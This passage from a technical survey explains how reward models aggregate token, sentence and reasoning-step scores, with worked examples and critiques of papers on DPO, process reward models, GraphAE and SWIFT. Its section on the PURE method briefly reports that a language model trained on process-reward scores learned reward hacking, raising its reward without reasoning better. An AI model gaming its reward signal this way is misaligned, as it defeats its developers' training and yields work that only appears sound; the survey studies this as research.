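3. An update to the reward model makes the observed ranking more probable. With the responses numbered from best to worst, the probability is the product over k of exp(eₖ) / (exp(eₖ) + … + exp(e_K)). For two responses this is the Bradley-Terry model.
4. The language model trains on the token scores. During the first half of its training, the loop periodically returns to the first step, because the model's writing changes and the reward model has to keep up.

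The aggregation function has no parameters of its own. For token scores r₁ to r_T, the four versions are:

- Sum: e = r₁ + … + r_T.
- Average: e = C · (r₁ + … + r_T) / T.
- Soft maximum: e = C · τ · log(exp(r₁/τ) + … + exp(r_T/τ)).
- Soft minimum: e = −C · τ · log(exp(−r₁/τ) + … + exp(−r_T/τ)).

C, the average length of the K responses, keeps the average on the same scale as the sum. A smaller temperature τ brings the soft versions closer to the highest or lowest token score. The experiments used τ = 2.

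Suppose response A has four tokens that each score 0.5, and response B has two tokens that score 0.9 and 0.3. C is then 3.

| Aggregation | A | B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 2.0 | 1.2 | A |
| Average | 1.5 | 1.8 | B |
| Soft maximum, τ = 2 | 9.8 | 6.0 | A |
| Soft minimum, τ = 2 | −6.8 | −2.4 | B |
| Soft maximum, τ = 0.1 | 1.9 | 2.7 | B |
| Soft minimum, τ = 0.1 | 1.1 | 0.9 | A |

B contains both the best and the worst token, so a maximum should favour B and a minimum should favour A. The soft versions do this at τ = 0.1, but at τ = 2 both preferences reverse because the responses differ in length. If all T tokens score r, the soft maximum is C(r + τ log T) and the soft minimum is C(r − τ log T), so the soft maximum rewards length and the soft minimum penalises it. Token scores can differ by at most 1, so at τ = 2 a response more than 1.65 times as long as another always gets the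 higher soft maximum and the lower soft minimum, whatever the token scores. Yang, Zhang and colleagues recommend the soft minimum partly because they consider it free of length effects, but the formula they give does depend on length. Taking the mean of the exponentials instead of their sum would remove this effect.

They tested the functions by training language models on two tasks. In the first, the model wrote a five-token prompt to make another language model classify texts correctly. In the second, it summarized news articles, and they measured the word overlap between its summaries and reference summaries (ROUGE-1).

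| Aggregation | SST-2 accuracy | Yelp accuracy | AG News accuracy | CNN/DailyMail ROUGE-1 | XSum ROUGE-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 92.6 | 94.7 | 82.8 | 40.70 | 33.27 |
| Average | 92.6 | 94.7 | 82.8 | 40.94 | 33.62 |
| Soft minimum | 91.9 | 94.4 | 82.4 | 40.78 | 33.57 |
| Soft maximum | 91.2 | 94.8 | 83.3 | 39.98 | 32.50 |

All prompts in the prompt task have the same length, so the sum and the average are equivalent. The other differences are smaller than the standard deviations across runs, which range from 0.5 to 2.5 points. The researchers suggest that one key token can make a prompt good, which would favour the maximum. But at τ = 2, a token scoring 1 has only 1.65 times as much influence on the soft maximum as a token scoring 0, so these runs hardly test that idea.

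The summarization results are more informative. The average beat the sum by 0.24 and 0.35 points, and the standard deviations of those four results over three seeds were at most 0.09. The soft maximum did worst. Length seems a likelier reason than the researchers' explanation, which is that a few keywords can't identify a good summary. The sum and the soft maximum both favour length, and they did worse than the other functions. The soft maximum favours it more strongly, since near the average length one more token adds about 2 to the soft maximum but at most 1 to the sum.

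These results measure the performance of the trained language models, not the accuracy of the reward models, and the preferences came from a metric called Meteor rather than from people. They are good evidence for averaging token scores rather than summing them when summaries differ in length, but they don't test this for human judgements. Reasoning problems call for other ways of combining scores, such as taking a hard minimum or a product over steps.

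Using token scores mattered more than how the model combined them. When Yang, Zhang and colleagues replaced the token scores with one score per text, their method no longer clearly outperformed earlier ones. In a note added in 2025, they report that dense rewards also helped an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained with proximal policy optimization. Its win rate on Arena-Hard, a test of difficult open-ended requests, was 49.3%, against 36.6% with one reward per response. That follow-up scores segments of text that are complete in meaning instead of single tokens, which the researchers had come to consider too fine a unit.

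### Sentence scores with learned weights

The weights in the combination can also be learned. *Preference Transformer* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2023) replaces Christiano and colleagues' plain sum with a weighted sum Σₜ wₜrₜ, where an attention layer computes the weights. *Sentence-level Reward Model can Generalize Better for Aligning LLM from Human Preference* (Qiu, Li and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar idea to sentences.

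The model splits the response into sentences and inserts a marker after each. The head computes a score at every marker. Because each score reflects all the text up to that point, the model subtracts the previous score to get the sentence's own score. If the running score is 0 after the prompt and then 1.0, 1.8 and 1.2 after three sentences, the sentences score 1.0, 0.8 and −0.6.

Adding the differences without weights would give 1.2, the score at the end of the response, because the intermediate values cancel. The design therefore differs from a last-token model only in its weights. The weights are a softmax over q·kᵢ, where the network computes q from the hidden state at the end of the response and kᵢ from the hidden state at the end of sentence i. If the weights are 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6, the response scores 0.2 + 0.16 − 0.36 = 0, because the poor last sentence gets three times the weight of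 each of the others.

Qiu and colleagues trained sentence-level, token-level and response-level models from Llama-3.1-8B on the same 64,000 prompts with the same settings. The sentence-level model beat the response-level model by 2.7 points on RewardBench, and its lead was largest in reasoning. They used each reward model to train a 3-billion-parameter language model and had DeepSeek-V3 compare the answers on AlpacaEval, a set of 805 everyday instructions. The language model trained with sentence scores won 58.5% of comparisons against the one trained with response scores, but only 51.4% after correcting for the judge's bias toward longer answers.

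Qiu and colleagues also tested the design using the running scores directly instead of their differences, and averaging them instead of applying learned weights. The language model trained this way won 40.1% of comparisons against the one trained with the full design, while a model trained with a response-level reward model won 44.0%. Without the differences and learned weights, scoring sentences was therefore no better than scoring the whole response.

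A second set of runs, without the inserted markers, complicates the picture. These are the win rates against the response-level model:

| Score of each sentence | Combination | Win rate | Corrected for length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running score | Average | 57.6% | 49.8% |
| Running score | Learned weights | 52.7% | 49.8% |
| Difference | Learned weights | 54.9% | 52.2% |

Here the simplest version has the highest raw win rate, and the full design leads only after the correction. With 805 prompts, the standard error of a win rate is about 1.8 points, so none of the corrected figures clearly differs from 50%. The researchers left out the remaining variant, which takes a plain average of the differences, because they consider it equivalent to a response-level model. By their formula, that average is the final score minus the prompt's score, divided by the number of sentences, so the two are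 equivalent only when both responses have the same number of sentences. The gain on RewardBench supports the full design, but the ablation doesn't show that learned weights are better than an average.

In another experiment, with a clearer result, they took an ordinary response-level model and used the change in its score after each sentence as the reward. The language model trained on these rewards lost 76.5% of comparisons with the one trained on the sentence-level model. A head that has learned only from complete responses scores incomplete ones poorly, so developers can't turn a last-token model into a token-level one just by applying its head to earlier tokens.

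### The implicit reward of a language model

Direct preference optimization (DPO), a method from 2023, trains a language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. It uses the Bradley-Terry loss with a reward defined by the language model's own probabilities:

r(x, y) = β log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)),

where π is the model in training, π_ref is the same model before training, and β is a fixed positive number. A language model's probability for a response is the product of its probabilities for the tokens, so the logarithm turns the reward into a sum:

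r(x, y) = Σₜ β log(π(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁) / π_ref(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)).

Each token's score is positive if training made the token more probable and negative if training made it less probable. Every model trained with DPO is thus also a reward model that sums token scores. Researchers call its reward implicit, to distinguish it from the explicit reward that a head computes from the hidden state.

Implicit reward models usually rank responses less accurately than explicit ones, especially out of distribution. To find out why, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained both types from the same language models with the same data and loss, changing only the readout (*Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*).

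The explicit model has the usual last-token head with a single vector, while the implicit model has a separate vector for every entry in the vocabulary. If h is the hidden state just before token t, then

log π(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁) = U[yₜ]·h − log Σᵥ exp(U[v]·h),

where U[v] is the vector for vocabulary entry v. An update that raises the reward of one response acts on the vectors of the tokens in that response. It may do nothing for a response that means the same in other words, and it can even lower that response's reward, because the probabilities at each position have to add up to 1.

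For example, suppose "yes" and "correct" are equally good ways to continue an answer, and each starts with probability 0.2. Training on a preferred response that contains "yes" raises its probability to 0.4. If all other tokens shrink in proportion, "correct" falls to 0.15. With β = 1, the implicit score is 0.69 for "yes" and −0.29 for "correct". An explicit model instead computes its score from the hidden state after the word. If the backbone represents the two continuations similarly, raising one score also raises the other.

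Razin and colleagues derived this difference from how the rewards change during gradient training. They also proved, for simplified settings, that an implicit model can fail on tokens it never saw in training while an explicit model succeeds, provided that its hidden states are well structured. To test the explanation, they trained six language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on UltraFeedback, a large preference dataset, and paraphrased or translated the test responses. Explicit models were more robust to these changes and also tended to do better on the original responses. On mathematics and code, implicit models did as well or better. If implicit models were weaker out of distribution in general, they should have done worse there too, so the result supports the explanation based on wording.

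The paper also argues that an implicit reward model, although it is a text generator, can recognise correct answers without learning to write them. This counts against the rival explanation that it has to learn the often harder task of writing. The reward depends on a ratio of probabilities. If training raises a correct answer's probability from one in a billion to three in a billion and leaves those of wrong answers unchanged, the correct answer gets a reward of 1.1β and the wrong ones get about zero, even though the model will almost never write the correct one. Razin and colleagues prove a general version of this and test it on Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. The implicit model distinguished correct routes from wrong ones with 99.3% accuracy, against 98.0% for the explicit model, and never generated a correct route.

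These experiments don't show that summing token scores is a mistake in general. The implicit readout differs from the explicit one in three ways: it sums token scores, it has a separate vector for each vocabulary entry, and it normalises over the vocabulary. The explanation depends on the last two. A model that applies one shared head to every token, such as SWIFT with its gated average, has neither the separate vectors nor the normalisation.

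### Spreading a finished score over the tokens

*Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Chan, Sun and colleagues, 2024) divides the score from an existing last-token reward model among the tokens, so that each token gets its own reward. The method takes the final layer's attention weights from the last position to the other tokens, averages them over the heads, and rescales them to add up to 1 over the response. Token t then receives the reward aₜ · r, where aₜ is its weight and r is the score of the whole response. The reward model already computes the attention weights when it scores the response, so the method adds almost no computation.

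Chan and colleagues prove that a policy which is optimal for the new rewards is also optimal for the original score. The intuition is simple: the shares add up to the whole, so every response still earns the same total. Any benefit has to come from faster or steadier training. They compared the method with the usual reward at the end of the response and with equal shares for all tokens. The figures are average reward-model scores during training:

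| Task | Attention shares | Equal shares | Reward at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive film reviews (GPT-2) | 8.32 | 6.60 | 7.21 |
| Summaries (GPT-J, 6 billion parameters) | 9.18 | 9.03 | 9.03 |
| Dialogue (OpenLLaMA, 7 billion parameters) | 6.55 | 6.44 | 5.78 |

On film reviews, splitting the reward among tokens by attention weight matched the best score of ordinary training in fewer than half the steps. Splitting it equally did worse than ordinary training, so the attention weights must have carried useful information. In dialogue, equal shares account for 0.66 of the 0.77-point gain. The differences on summaries are within the margin of error. When rated by a judge model, dialogue answers from attention shares beat those from ordinary training 69.3% of the time, but equal shares were not compared in this way, so it is unclear how much of this is due to attention. When the researchers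 forced GPT-2 to write longer reviews, ordinary training became unstable, while every method that spread the reward stayed stable.

Attention weights are weak evidence of which tokens determined the score. A high weight on a full stop may reflect the sentence before it, because the full stop's hidden state can summarise that sentence. The weight also doesn't measure what the network takes from that position, which may hardly affect the score. In Dou and colleagues' reward model, most attention went to markers outside the response, and the rescaling step discards such attention.

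Attention weights are also never negative, as Chan and colleagues acknowledge, so a false claim in a good response gets a positive reward if the model attends to it. The sign of the score is partly arbitrary, since training doesn't fix the scores' zero point. Subtracting 3 from all scores turns a response's score of 2 into −1 and makes the reward for each of its tokens negative.

### Using more than the final score

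A linear head computes the score from a single direction in the last hidden state and ignores the rest of it. Li, Fu and Guo (2026), in *Representation-Aware Advantage Estimation*, use the whole vector to correct noisy scores. Their method, GraphAE, works with algorithms that sample several responses to the same prompt. It measures how close the responses are in the reward model's hidden space and pulls the scores of close ones together. If r is the vector of the original scores, the corrected scores are

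r̃ = (I + λL)⁻¹ r,

where λ sets the strength of the correction. The matrix L comes from the similarities Kᵢⱼ = exp(−‖zᵢ − zⱼ‖² / 2s²), where zᵢ is the last token's hidden state for response i and s is a typical distance within the group. L has −Kᵢⱼ off the diagonal, and its diagonal makes each row add up to zero.

With λ = 1, two responses with identical hidden states and noisy scores of 4 and 1 would move to 3 and 2. The correction can also break a tie between two responses if only one of them lies close to a third, high-scoring response, because that one's score rises more.

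Li and colleagues used a reward model that was already trained and kept the rest of the training the same. With group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the corrected scores raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct from 51.5% to 57.8% on Arena-Hard and from 36.3% to 42.9% on length-controlled AlpacaEval 2.0. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the AlpacaEval figure rose from 34.9% to 37.6%.

One baseline shows roughly how noisy these results are. It moves every score towards the group's mean by the same fraction. In the paper's formula, GRPO subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation, which cancels this change, so the baseline should behave like ordinary GRPO. Yet its AlpacaEval results ranged from 34.5% to 36.4% across four fractions. If the training code follows the formula, this difference of about two points is noise. The gain on Qwen is well above that, but the gain on Llama is not much larger.

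The ablations support the claim that the reward model's hidden states hold information missing from its score. Measuring closeness by the scores brought almost no improvement, and measuring it by the hidden states of the language model being trained brought a moderate one. Randomly reassigning the reward model's hidden states to responses made results worse than ordinary GRPO. GraphAE still gives one reward per response, so it doesn't identify which sentence was at fault.

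In *S2T-RLHF*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) address that problem by changing the response and measuring the effect on the reward model. They don't use the model's attention because they think it may not reflect what tokens contribute. Their method replaces each sentence with several alternatives, has the reward model score each altered response, and records how much the score and the sentence's embedding change. A regression on these changes gives each sentence an influence vector, and a formula from bargaining theory then divides the total score among the sentences. When the vectors are at right angles, each sentence's share is proportional to the length of its vector. For example, if a response has two sentences and one has a vector three times as long as the other's, that sentence receives three quarters of the score. A small network, trained during the reinforcement learning, then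 divides each sentence's share among its tokens.

The method measures a sentence's importance better than attention does, but its shares are also always positive, so they don't distinguish sentences that improved the response from sentences that made it worse. A sentence whose removal would raise the score has a long influence vector, so it can receive a large part of a positive reward.

In a test on Gemma-2-9B, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, S2T-RLHF won 51.5% of comparisons against Chan and colleagues' attention shares and lost 38.0%. With a reward model as the judge, it won 48.7% and lost 43.8%. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of replacing attention, because S2T-RLHF also has the trained network that weights tokens. That network may matter a good deal, since a version that divided the score among sentences but gave every token in a sentence an equal share lost to the full method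 by 54.5% to 35.4%. Ordinary training with one score per response lost to the full method by about the same margin.

Chen and colleagues value the sentence stage mainly for stability. They report that token weights without the sentence stage were more likely to destabilise early training at aggressive settings, while training with sentence shares alone stayed comparatively stable. But the sentence stage requires extra computation, because the reward model has to score several altered versions of every response.

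## Combining the scores of reasoning steps

A solution to a mathematics problem usually consists of several steps, and one wrong step can make the answer wrong. A process reward model (PRM) scores each step. It applies its head to the hidden state of the step's last token, often a line break, and predicts whether the step is correct.

Each step in the training data has a label, so training needs no preference pairs. In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) replaced a language model's output layer with a small head that computes one number per step. They trained it mainly with cross-entropy, a loss of −log p for a correct step and −log(1 − p) for an incorrect one, where p is the predicted probability that the step is correct. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2024) kept the output layer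 and trained the model to predict a positive, negative or neutral label after each step.

Choosing between solutions requires one score per solution, but neither loss includes such a score. After training, developers usually pick a rule for combining the step scores. The software library Scorio offers five rules, and switching between them requires no retraining. Process reward models are therefore the clearest case of a representation that was not trained for its readout, although this is less true of some rules than of others.

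### Four rules

For step scores p₁ to p_n, the common rules are:

- Product: p₁ × p₂ × … × p_n.
- Minimum: the lowest of the n scores.
- Last step: p_n.
- Mean: (p₁ + p₂ + … + p_n) / n.

Suppose solution A has six steps that each score 0.9, and solution B has three steps that score 0.99, 0.99 and 0.6.

| Rule | A | B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product | 0.531 | 0.588 | B |
| Minimum | 0.9 | 0.6 | A |
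| Last step | 0.9 | 0.6 | A |
| Mean | 0.9 | 0.86 | A |

A loses under the product because its six slightly doubtful steps lower the score more than B's one very doubtful step. This is reasonable if each of A's steps really has a 10% chance of being wrong, since A then has a 47% chance of containing an error, compared with 41% for B. But if the model gives 0.9 to any step that looks unremarkable, the product penalises A just for being longer. Splitting a sound step in two can also lower the product.

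The last-step rule depends on the order of the scores. If B's weak step came first, its last-step score would be 0.99 and B would win. The mean dilutes an isolated error, as it does with token scores. *Unmasking Reasoning Processes* (2026) found such an effect when ranking language models by their average step scores. The average fell by about 23% from the top-ranked model to the lowest, whereas a stricter measure, which penalises the first error, fell by about 52%.

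The product has the closest connection to training. Lightman and colleagues' annotators stopped at the first wrong step, so the model trained only on steps whose predecessors were all correct. Its score for a step therefore estimates the probability that the step is correct given that the earlier ones are. Multiplying these conditional probabilities gives the probability that the whole solution is free of errors, without assuming that errors are independent. If the first error is at step k, the cross-entropy losses add up to

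−log(p₁ × … × pₖ₋₁ × (1 − pₖ)),

which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the first error occurs exactly there. For a correct solution, the sum is −log of the product. Training on labels of this kind thus fits a model of where the first error occurs, and the product is that model's probability that there is none.

### Tests with human labels

In practice, this connection gave the product little advantage. Lightman and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4 on PRM800K, their collection of 800,000 step labels, and used it to choose among 1,860 solutions to each of 500 competition problems. When they counted neutral steps, which are correct but make no progress, as positive, the product picked a correct answer for 78.2% of the problems and the minimum for 77.6%. When they counted neutral steps as negative, the order reversed, with 77.4% for the product and 77.8% for the minimum. These four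 figures differ by at most 0.8 points, or four problems, and each has a standard error of about 1.8 points.

The type of supervision mattered more. A model trained only on whether the final answer was correct reached 72.4%. That model was trained on a different set of solutions, but step labels also gave better results when the researchers trained smaller models on identical solutions.

*Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2024) compared seven rules for combining step scores, using Llemma, a language model for mathematics. The reward models were trained on easier problems and tested on problems of all difficulty levels. The minimum worked well for best-of-N, and the product worked well for weighted voting, in which each solution votes for its final answer with a weight equal to its score. The paper presents these comparisons as plots without numbers.

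In one example, the problem is to find how far a robot travels in 90 seconds at a given speed. The correct answer is 10 metres, but 139 sampled solutions gave 36 and only 99 gave 10. The reward model's scores added up to 11.3 for the wrong answer and 23.7 for the correct one, so weighted voting selected 10 even though most solutions gave 36.

The product probably suits voting because it gives bad solutions very little weight. If a solution has three steps that each score 0.1, its minimum is 0.1 but its product is 0.001. A hundred such solutions would have a total weight of 10 under the minimum and 0.1 under the product. Best-of-N uses only the highest-scoring solution, so it matters less how close to zero the bad ones score.

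In these tests, the last-step rule did poorly with human labels but much better with Math-Shepherd, a dataset with automatically labeled steps. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues offer an explanation for the difference.

### When a label predicts the final answer

Human labels for each step are expensive, so researchers often use Monte Carlo estimation. A language model completes the solution several times from a given step, and a program calculates the percentage of completions that reach the known correct answer. *Multi-step Problem Solving Through a Verifier* (2024) trained a model to predict this percentage at the last token of each step. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues used eight completions per step. Their "soft" label was the share that succeeded, and their "hard" label was positive if at least one did.

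These labels measure whether the language model can still reach the correct answer, not whether the step is correct. A wrong step can get a positive label if a completion repairs the mistake or reaches the right answer by faulty reasoning. A correct step can get a low label if the rest of the problem is hard.

For example, one solution might start with a valid but unusual idea that the model rarely manages to finish, and its steps might score 0.2, 0.5 and 0.95. Another solution's steps might score 0.5, 0.5 and 0.4. Both the minimum (0.4 against 0.2) and the product (0.100 against 0.095) are higher for the second solution. But the first solution's low early scores only reflect difficulties it later overcame. Its last score estimates its chance of being correct once the work is done.

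After the last step, nothing remains to complete, so the label is whether the answer is correct. A last-step score trained on such labels is therefore an outcome reward, computed at the end of the text as in the last-token models. The scores at earlier steps are forecasts of the same outcome, so multiplying them all would wrongly treat each one as a separate condition. If the labels instead mark whether each step is correct, the last step's score may not reflect an earlier error, so the minimum or the product is more suitable.

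To test this, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues applied three rules to reward models trained on six sets of labels. The reward models chose among eight solutions by Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct. The figures are average accuracies over seven test sets.

| Labels | Samples | Minimum | Product | Last step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo, hard | 860,000 | 64.1% | 65.9% | 66.7% |
| Monte Carlo, hard | 3 million | 64.0% | 65.5% | 66.9% |
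| Monte Carlo, soft | 3 million | 63.7% | 64.4% | 65.5% |
| Math-Shepherd (Monte Carlo) | 440,000 | 64.9% | 64.3% | 65.4% |
| Human | 264,000 | 65.6% | 64.9% | 64.7% |
| Language model as judge | 860,000 | 65.6% | 65.3% | 65.3% |

The last step's score worked best for all four sets of Monte Carlo labels, beating the minimum by up to 2.9 points. For labels that mark whether the step itself is correct, the minimum worked best, but it beat the last step by only 0.9 and 0.3 points, and the product tied with the last step on the judge's labels. The results are good evidence for using the last step with Monte Carlo labels, but only weak evidence against using it with the others. Choosing the most common of the eight answers, without a reward model, gave 66.2%.

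How to combine step scores also depends on how the training labels treat steps after an error. *AutoPRM* (2024) labels every step after the first significant error as incorrect, so the last label alone shows whether an error occurred. Under the labels in *VersaPRM* (2025), a good step can correct an earlier mistake, so taking the minimum step score gives a low score even to a solution that recovered.

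### What best-of-N leaves out

These tests count a choice as right if its final answer is right, so they favour rules that predict the answer over rules that detect bad reasoning. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues had people check solutions by Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct that reached the correct answer. The checkers found a flawed step in 5.1% of those solutions on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and in 43.4% on the much harder Omni-MATH. A rule that gives such solutions low scores can lose accuracy on best-of-N, even though process reward models are meant to detect flawed steps.

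The same researchers also used ProcessBench, a benchmark that tests whether a model can find the first wrong step. The model trained on 860,000 samples with Monte Carlo labels scored 40.1, while the one trained on human labels scored 56.5 with less than a third of the data. But the Monte Carlo model was a point better at best-of-8 with the product rule. The researchers note that using the last step's score departs from the original purpose of a process reward model.

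Even the minimum step score can mainly measure the final answer. In four of the eleven models examined, the lowest score fell on the last step in more than 40% of the chosen solutions, so the minimum and the last-step rule gave those solutions the same score. The labels don't fully explain this, because the share was 44.5% for one model trained on Math-Shepherd and 9.8% for another.

Better labels helped more than a better rule for combining step scores. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues kept only those of their 3 million Monte Carlo samples where a language model judge agreed with the label on where the error was. With hard labels, this raised the ProcessBench score from 40.2 to 66.5 and best-of-8 accuracy from 65.4% to 67.2%.

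### Letting early steps use later ones

Because attention is causal, the score of an early step can't reflect what comes after it. *The Bidirectional Process Reward Model* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) runs the model on each solution twice, once with the steps in order and once with them reversed. A small learned function, called a gate, then sets the weights for combining each step's two scores.

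They trained on Math-Shepherd labels and compared four rules across 54 combinations of backbone, loss, test set and solution-writing model. Best-of-N accuracy averaged 47.45% for the mean, 47.34% for the minimum, 47.01% for the product and 45.88% for the maximum. They kept the minimum anyway, arguing that a single error invalidates a proof. That argument suits labels that mark whether each step is correct better than it suits Math-Shepherd's labels. They did not test using only the last step's score, which was the best rule for labels like Math-Shepherd's in Zhang, Zheng and colleagues' experiment. That rule might do less well here, because the reversed text puts the last step first, so its score can't draw on the rest of the solution.

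Using the maximum step score worked surprisingly well. It came within 1.6 points of using the mean, and it was the best rule when a 1-billion-parameter backbone scored the output of one of the three models that wrote solutions. Most wrong solutions contain at least one good step, so the maximum would be nearly useless if each score reflected only the quality of its own step. The step scores therefore probably contain a good deal of information about the whole solution, which would also explain why the choice of rule matters so little.

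The second pass made a larger difference, raising average accuracy by 3.3 to 4.2 points, depending on the backbone. It doubles the computation, but averaging two separately trained forward models takes about as much and gave smaller gains in every setting tested. Changing what the hidden states could contain therefore helped more than changing how the rule combined the scores.

### Training a score for the whole solution

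Developers can also train the model to judge the whole solution, so that the final score no longer depends on a rule chosen afterwards. Sun and colleagues mixed step labels with examples that label only the whole solution, at its end. This trains the last position to give an overall verdict while the earlier positions still judge steps. They compared 7-billion-parameter models:

| Training labels | Accuracy on steps | Accuracy on whole solutions |
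|---|---|---|
| Outcome only | 64.3% | 71.7% |
| Steps only | 80.4% | 63.5% |
| Both | 79.8% | 74.4% |

When the step labels came from people, the combined model also chose better solutions than the other two. With Math-Shepherd labels, the extra outcome examples brought no significant improvement, perhaps because those labels already come from final answers, as Sun and colleagues suggest. The last-step rule also worked much better on the combined model than on the model trained only on human step labels, as one would expect if a rule works best when the model has been trained for it at the position it uses.

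*BioPRM* (2026), a model that checks laboratory protocols in biology, has a separate head that scores the whole protocol. The head reached an average precision of 93.51%, compared with 91.83% for an outcome reward model. Average precision measures how well the scores separate sound protocols from faulty ones. This comparison doesn't show whether the head is better than taking the minimum or product of the same model's step scores.

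*PRISM* (2026) combines the two kinds of judgement with a fixed formula. A language model labels each step as correct, neutral or incorrect and gives a separate verdict on the final answer. The score is a + b × s, where s is the share of correct steps, with neutral steps counting half, and a and b depend on the verdict. Solutions with a "correct" verdict score at least 0.5. Step quality ranks solutions that have the same verdict but can't override the verdict.

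### The minimum in reinforcement learning

A reinforcement learning algorithm that trains a language model on step scores normally adds them up. If the scores are positive, the sum favours longer solutions, as with token scores. Suppose four steps score 0.9, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.9. Adding an unnecessary fifth step that scores 0.9 raises the sum from 2.8 to 3.7, but the minimum stays at 0.2 until the model fixes the bad step.

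Cheng, Li and colleagues propose a method called PURE, which replaces the sum of the step scores with their minimum. They argue that training should combine step scores the way researchers already do for best-of-N. When they used PURE to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B with rewards only from the process reward model, the model still eventually learned to raise its reward without reasoning better, which is called reward hacking. Mixing in 10% verifiable rewards, which come from checking the final answer, reduced reward hacking enough for 500 stable training steps.

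Scoring a solution by its lowest step score removes the incentive to add steps, but a language model can still raise that score by writing only steps that the reward model scores highly, whether or not they solve the problem. *VeriGate* (2026) explains that process reward models learn from imperfect labels, and a language model trained directly on their scores can exploit the resulting flaws. Changing the aggregation rule doesn't correct wrong step scores.

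## Training only the readout on a frozen model: SWIFT

The reward models in the last three sections are mostly language models fine-tuned for judging, and they have to process a response again after another model has written it. But the model that wrote the response has already computed a hidden state for every token in every layer. In *Mining Intrinsic Rewards from LLM Hidden States for Efficient Best-of-N Sampling*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025) train a small readout on those hidden states and leave the language model unchanged. They call the method SWIFT, short for Simple Weighted Intrinsic Feedback Technique.

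They first checked whether the hidden states contain anything useful for judging a solution. They had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct attempt 3,000 competition problems from the MATH dataset. For each layer, they averaged the hidden states over a solution's tokens, compressed the average to 50 dimensions and fitted a linear classifier to predict whether the answer was correct. Each layer's classifier was right about 80% of the time on held-out solutions.

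That figure probably overstates how much best-of-N can gain. The classifier scores solutions to different problems, so it can do well by detecting easy problems, which the model usually gets right. Best-of-N selects among answers to the same problem, and the problem's difficulty doesn't help tell them apart.

### One linear map for scores and gates

For each token t, SWIFT joins the hidden states from all layers end to end into one long vector hₜ. A linear map turns this vector into two numbers:

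rₜ = w·hₜ + b and gₜ = σ(v·hₜ + c).

The first is the token's score. The second is its gate, which the sigmoid σ keeps between 0 and 1. The reward for the whole response is the average of the scores, weighted by the gates:

R = (g₁r₁ + … + g_T r_T) / (g₁ + … + g_T).

The four-token response from the first section had token scores of 1, −2, 1 and 1. If the gates are 0.1, 0.9, 0.1 and 0.1, the numerator is 0.1 − 1.8 + 0.1 + 0.1 = −1.5 and the gates add up to 1.2, so the reward is −1.25. With equal gates it would be 0.25.

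With a linear head, averaging token scores gives the same result as scoring the averaged token vectors, so SWIFT is a kind of attention pooling with a sigmoid in place of the usual softmax. The sigmoid makes it harder to single out one token, such as a wrong word, because no gate can exceed 1 and the gates on all the other tokens must therefore be close to 0. In a 400-token response, a token with a gate of 1 receives 2.4% of the weight if all the other gates are 0.1, and 20% if they are 0.01.

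Applying one linear map to the joined vector is the same as applying a separate linear map to each layer's part and adding the results. So training can adjust how much each layer contributes, whereas most reward models use only the final layer.

SWIFT's readout for Llama-3.1-8B has about 270,000 parameters, while the reward models Guo and colleagues compare it with have between 6.7 and 13 billion. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers plus an embedding layer, which supplies the vectors that enter the first layer. Each produces 4,096 numbers per token, so the joined vector has 33 × 4,096 = 135,168 entries. Two sets of weights and two bias terms make 270,338 parameters, which agrees with the reported 2.7 × 10⁵. Leaving out the embedding layer would give 262,146, or 2.6 × 10⁵, so the reported figure includes it.

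Storing the joined vectors for a 500-token response at 16-bit precision would take about 135 megabytes. SWIFT can avoid this when scoring a response by computing rₜ and gₜ as the model generates each token and keeping only the two running sums. Training needs the vectors themselves, so developers have to store them or run the language model again.

The training labels mark whether the final answer is correct, which makes SWIFT an outcome reward model. The loss is the cross-entropy used for process reward models, applied once to the whole answer, with σ(R) as the predicted probability that the answer is correct. Unlike the Bradley-Terry loss, it gives the scores a fixed zero point.

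### Results on best-of-N

Guo and colleagues tested SWIFT with three models that wrote the answers: Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Ministral-8B-Instruct. For each dataset they trained on 6,000 questions with eight answers each and tested on 500 others. They compared it with six public reward models and with a fine-tuned version of one of them, EurusRM-7B. These are percentages of correct answers, averaged over the three models and over N = 4, 16 and 64:

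| Dataset | SWIFT | Best public reward model | Fine-tuned EurusRM-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 57.5 | 52.9 | 51.1 |
| GSM8K (school maths) | 89.0 | 85.4 | 88.4 |
| AQuA-RAT (multiple-choice maths) | 72.8 | 70.2 | 67.9 |
| Imbue Code Comprehension | 71.7 | 62.4 | 63.7 |
| HellaSwag (choosing how a text continues) | 80.8 | 73.8 | 77.8 |

On a sixth dataset, CoinFlip, SWIFT and the fine-tuned model were within 0.1 points of each other. The 0.6-point gap on GSM8K is also too small to mean much, since it amounts to three questions out of 500. SWIFT's advantage on MATH is more convincing. When choosing among 64 answers from Llama-3.1-8B, SWIFT picked a correct one for 62.6% of the problems, and the best public model did so for 53.4%. A single answer from Llama was correct 47.2% of the time.

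SWIFT also takes orders of magnitude less time and computation per response, because the frozen model has already done most of the computation in writing the answer. Its accuracy was still rising at 6,000 training questions.

### Advantages built into the comparison

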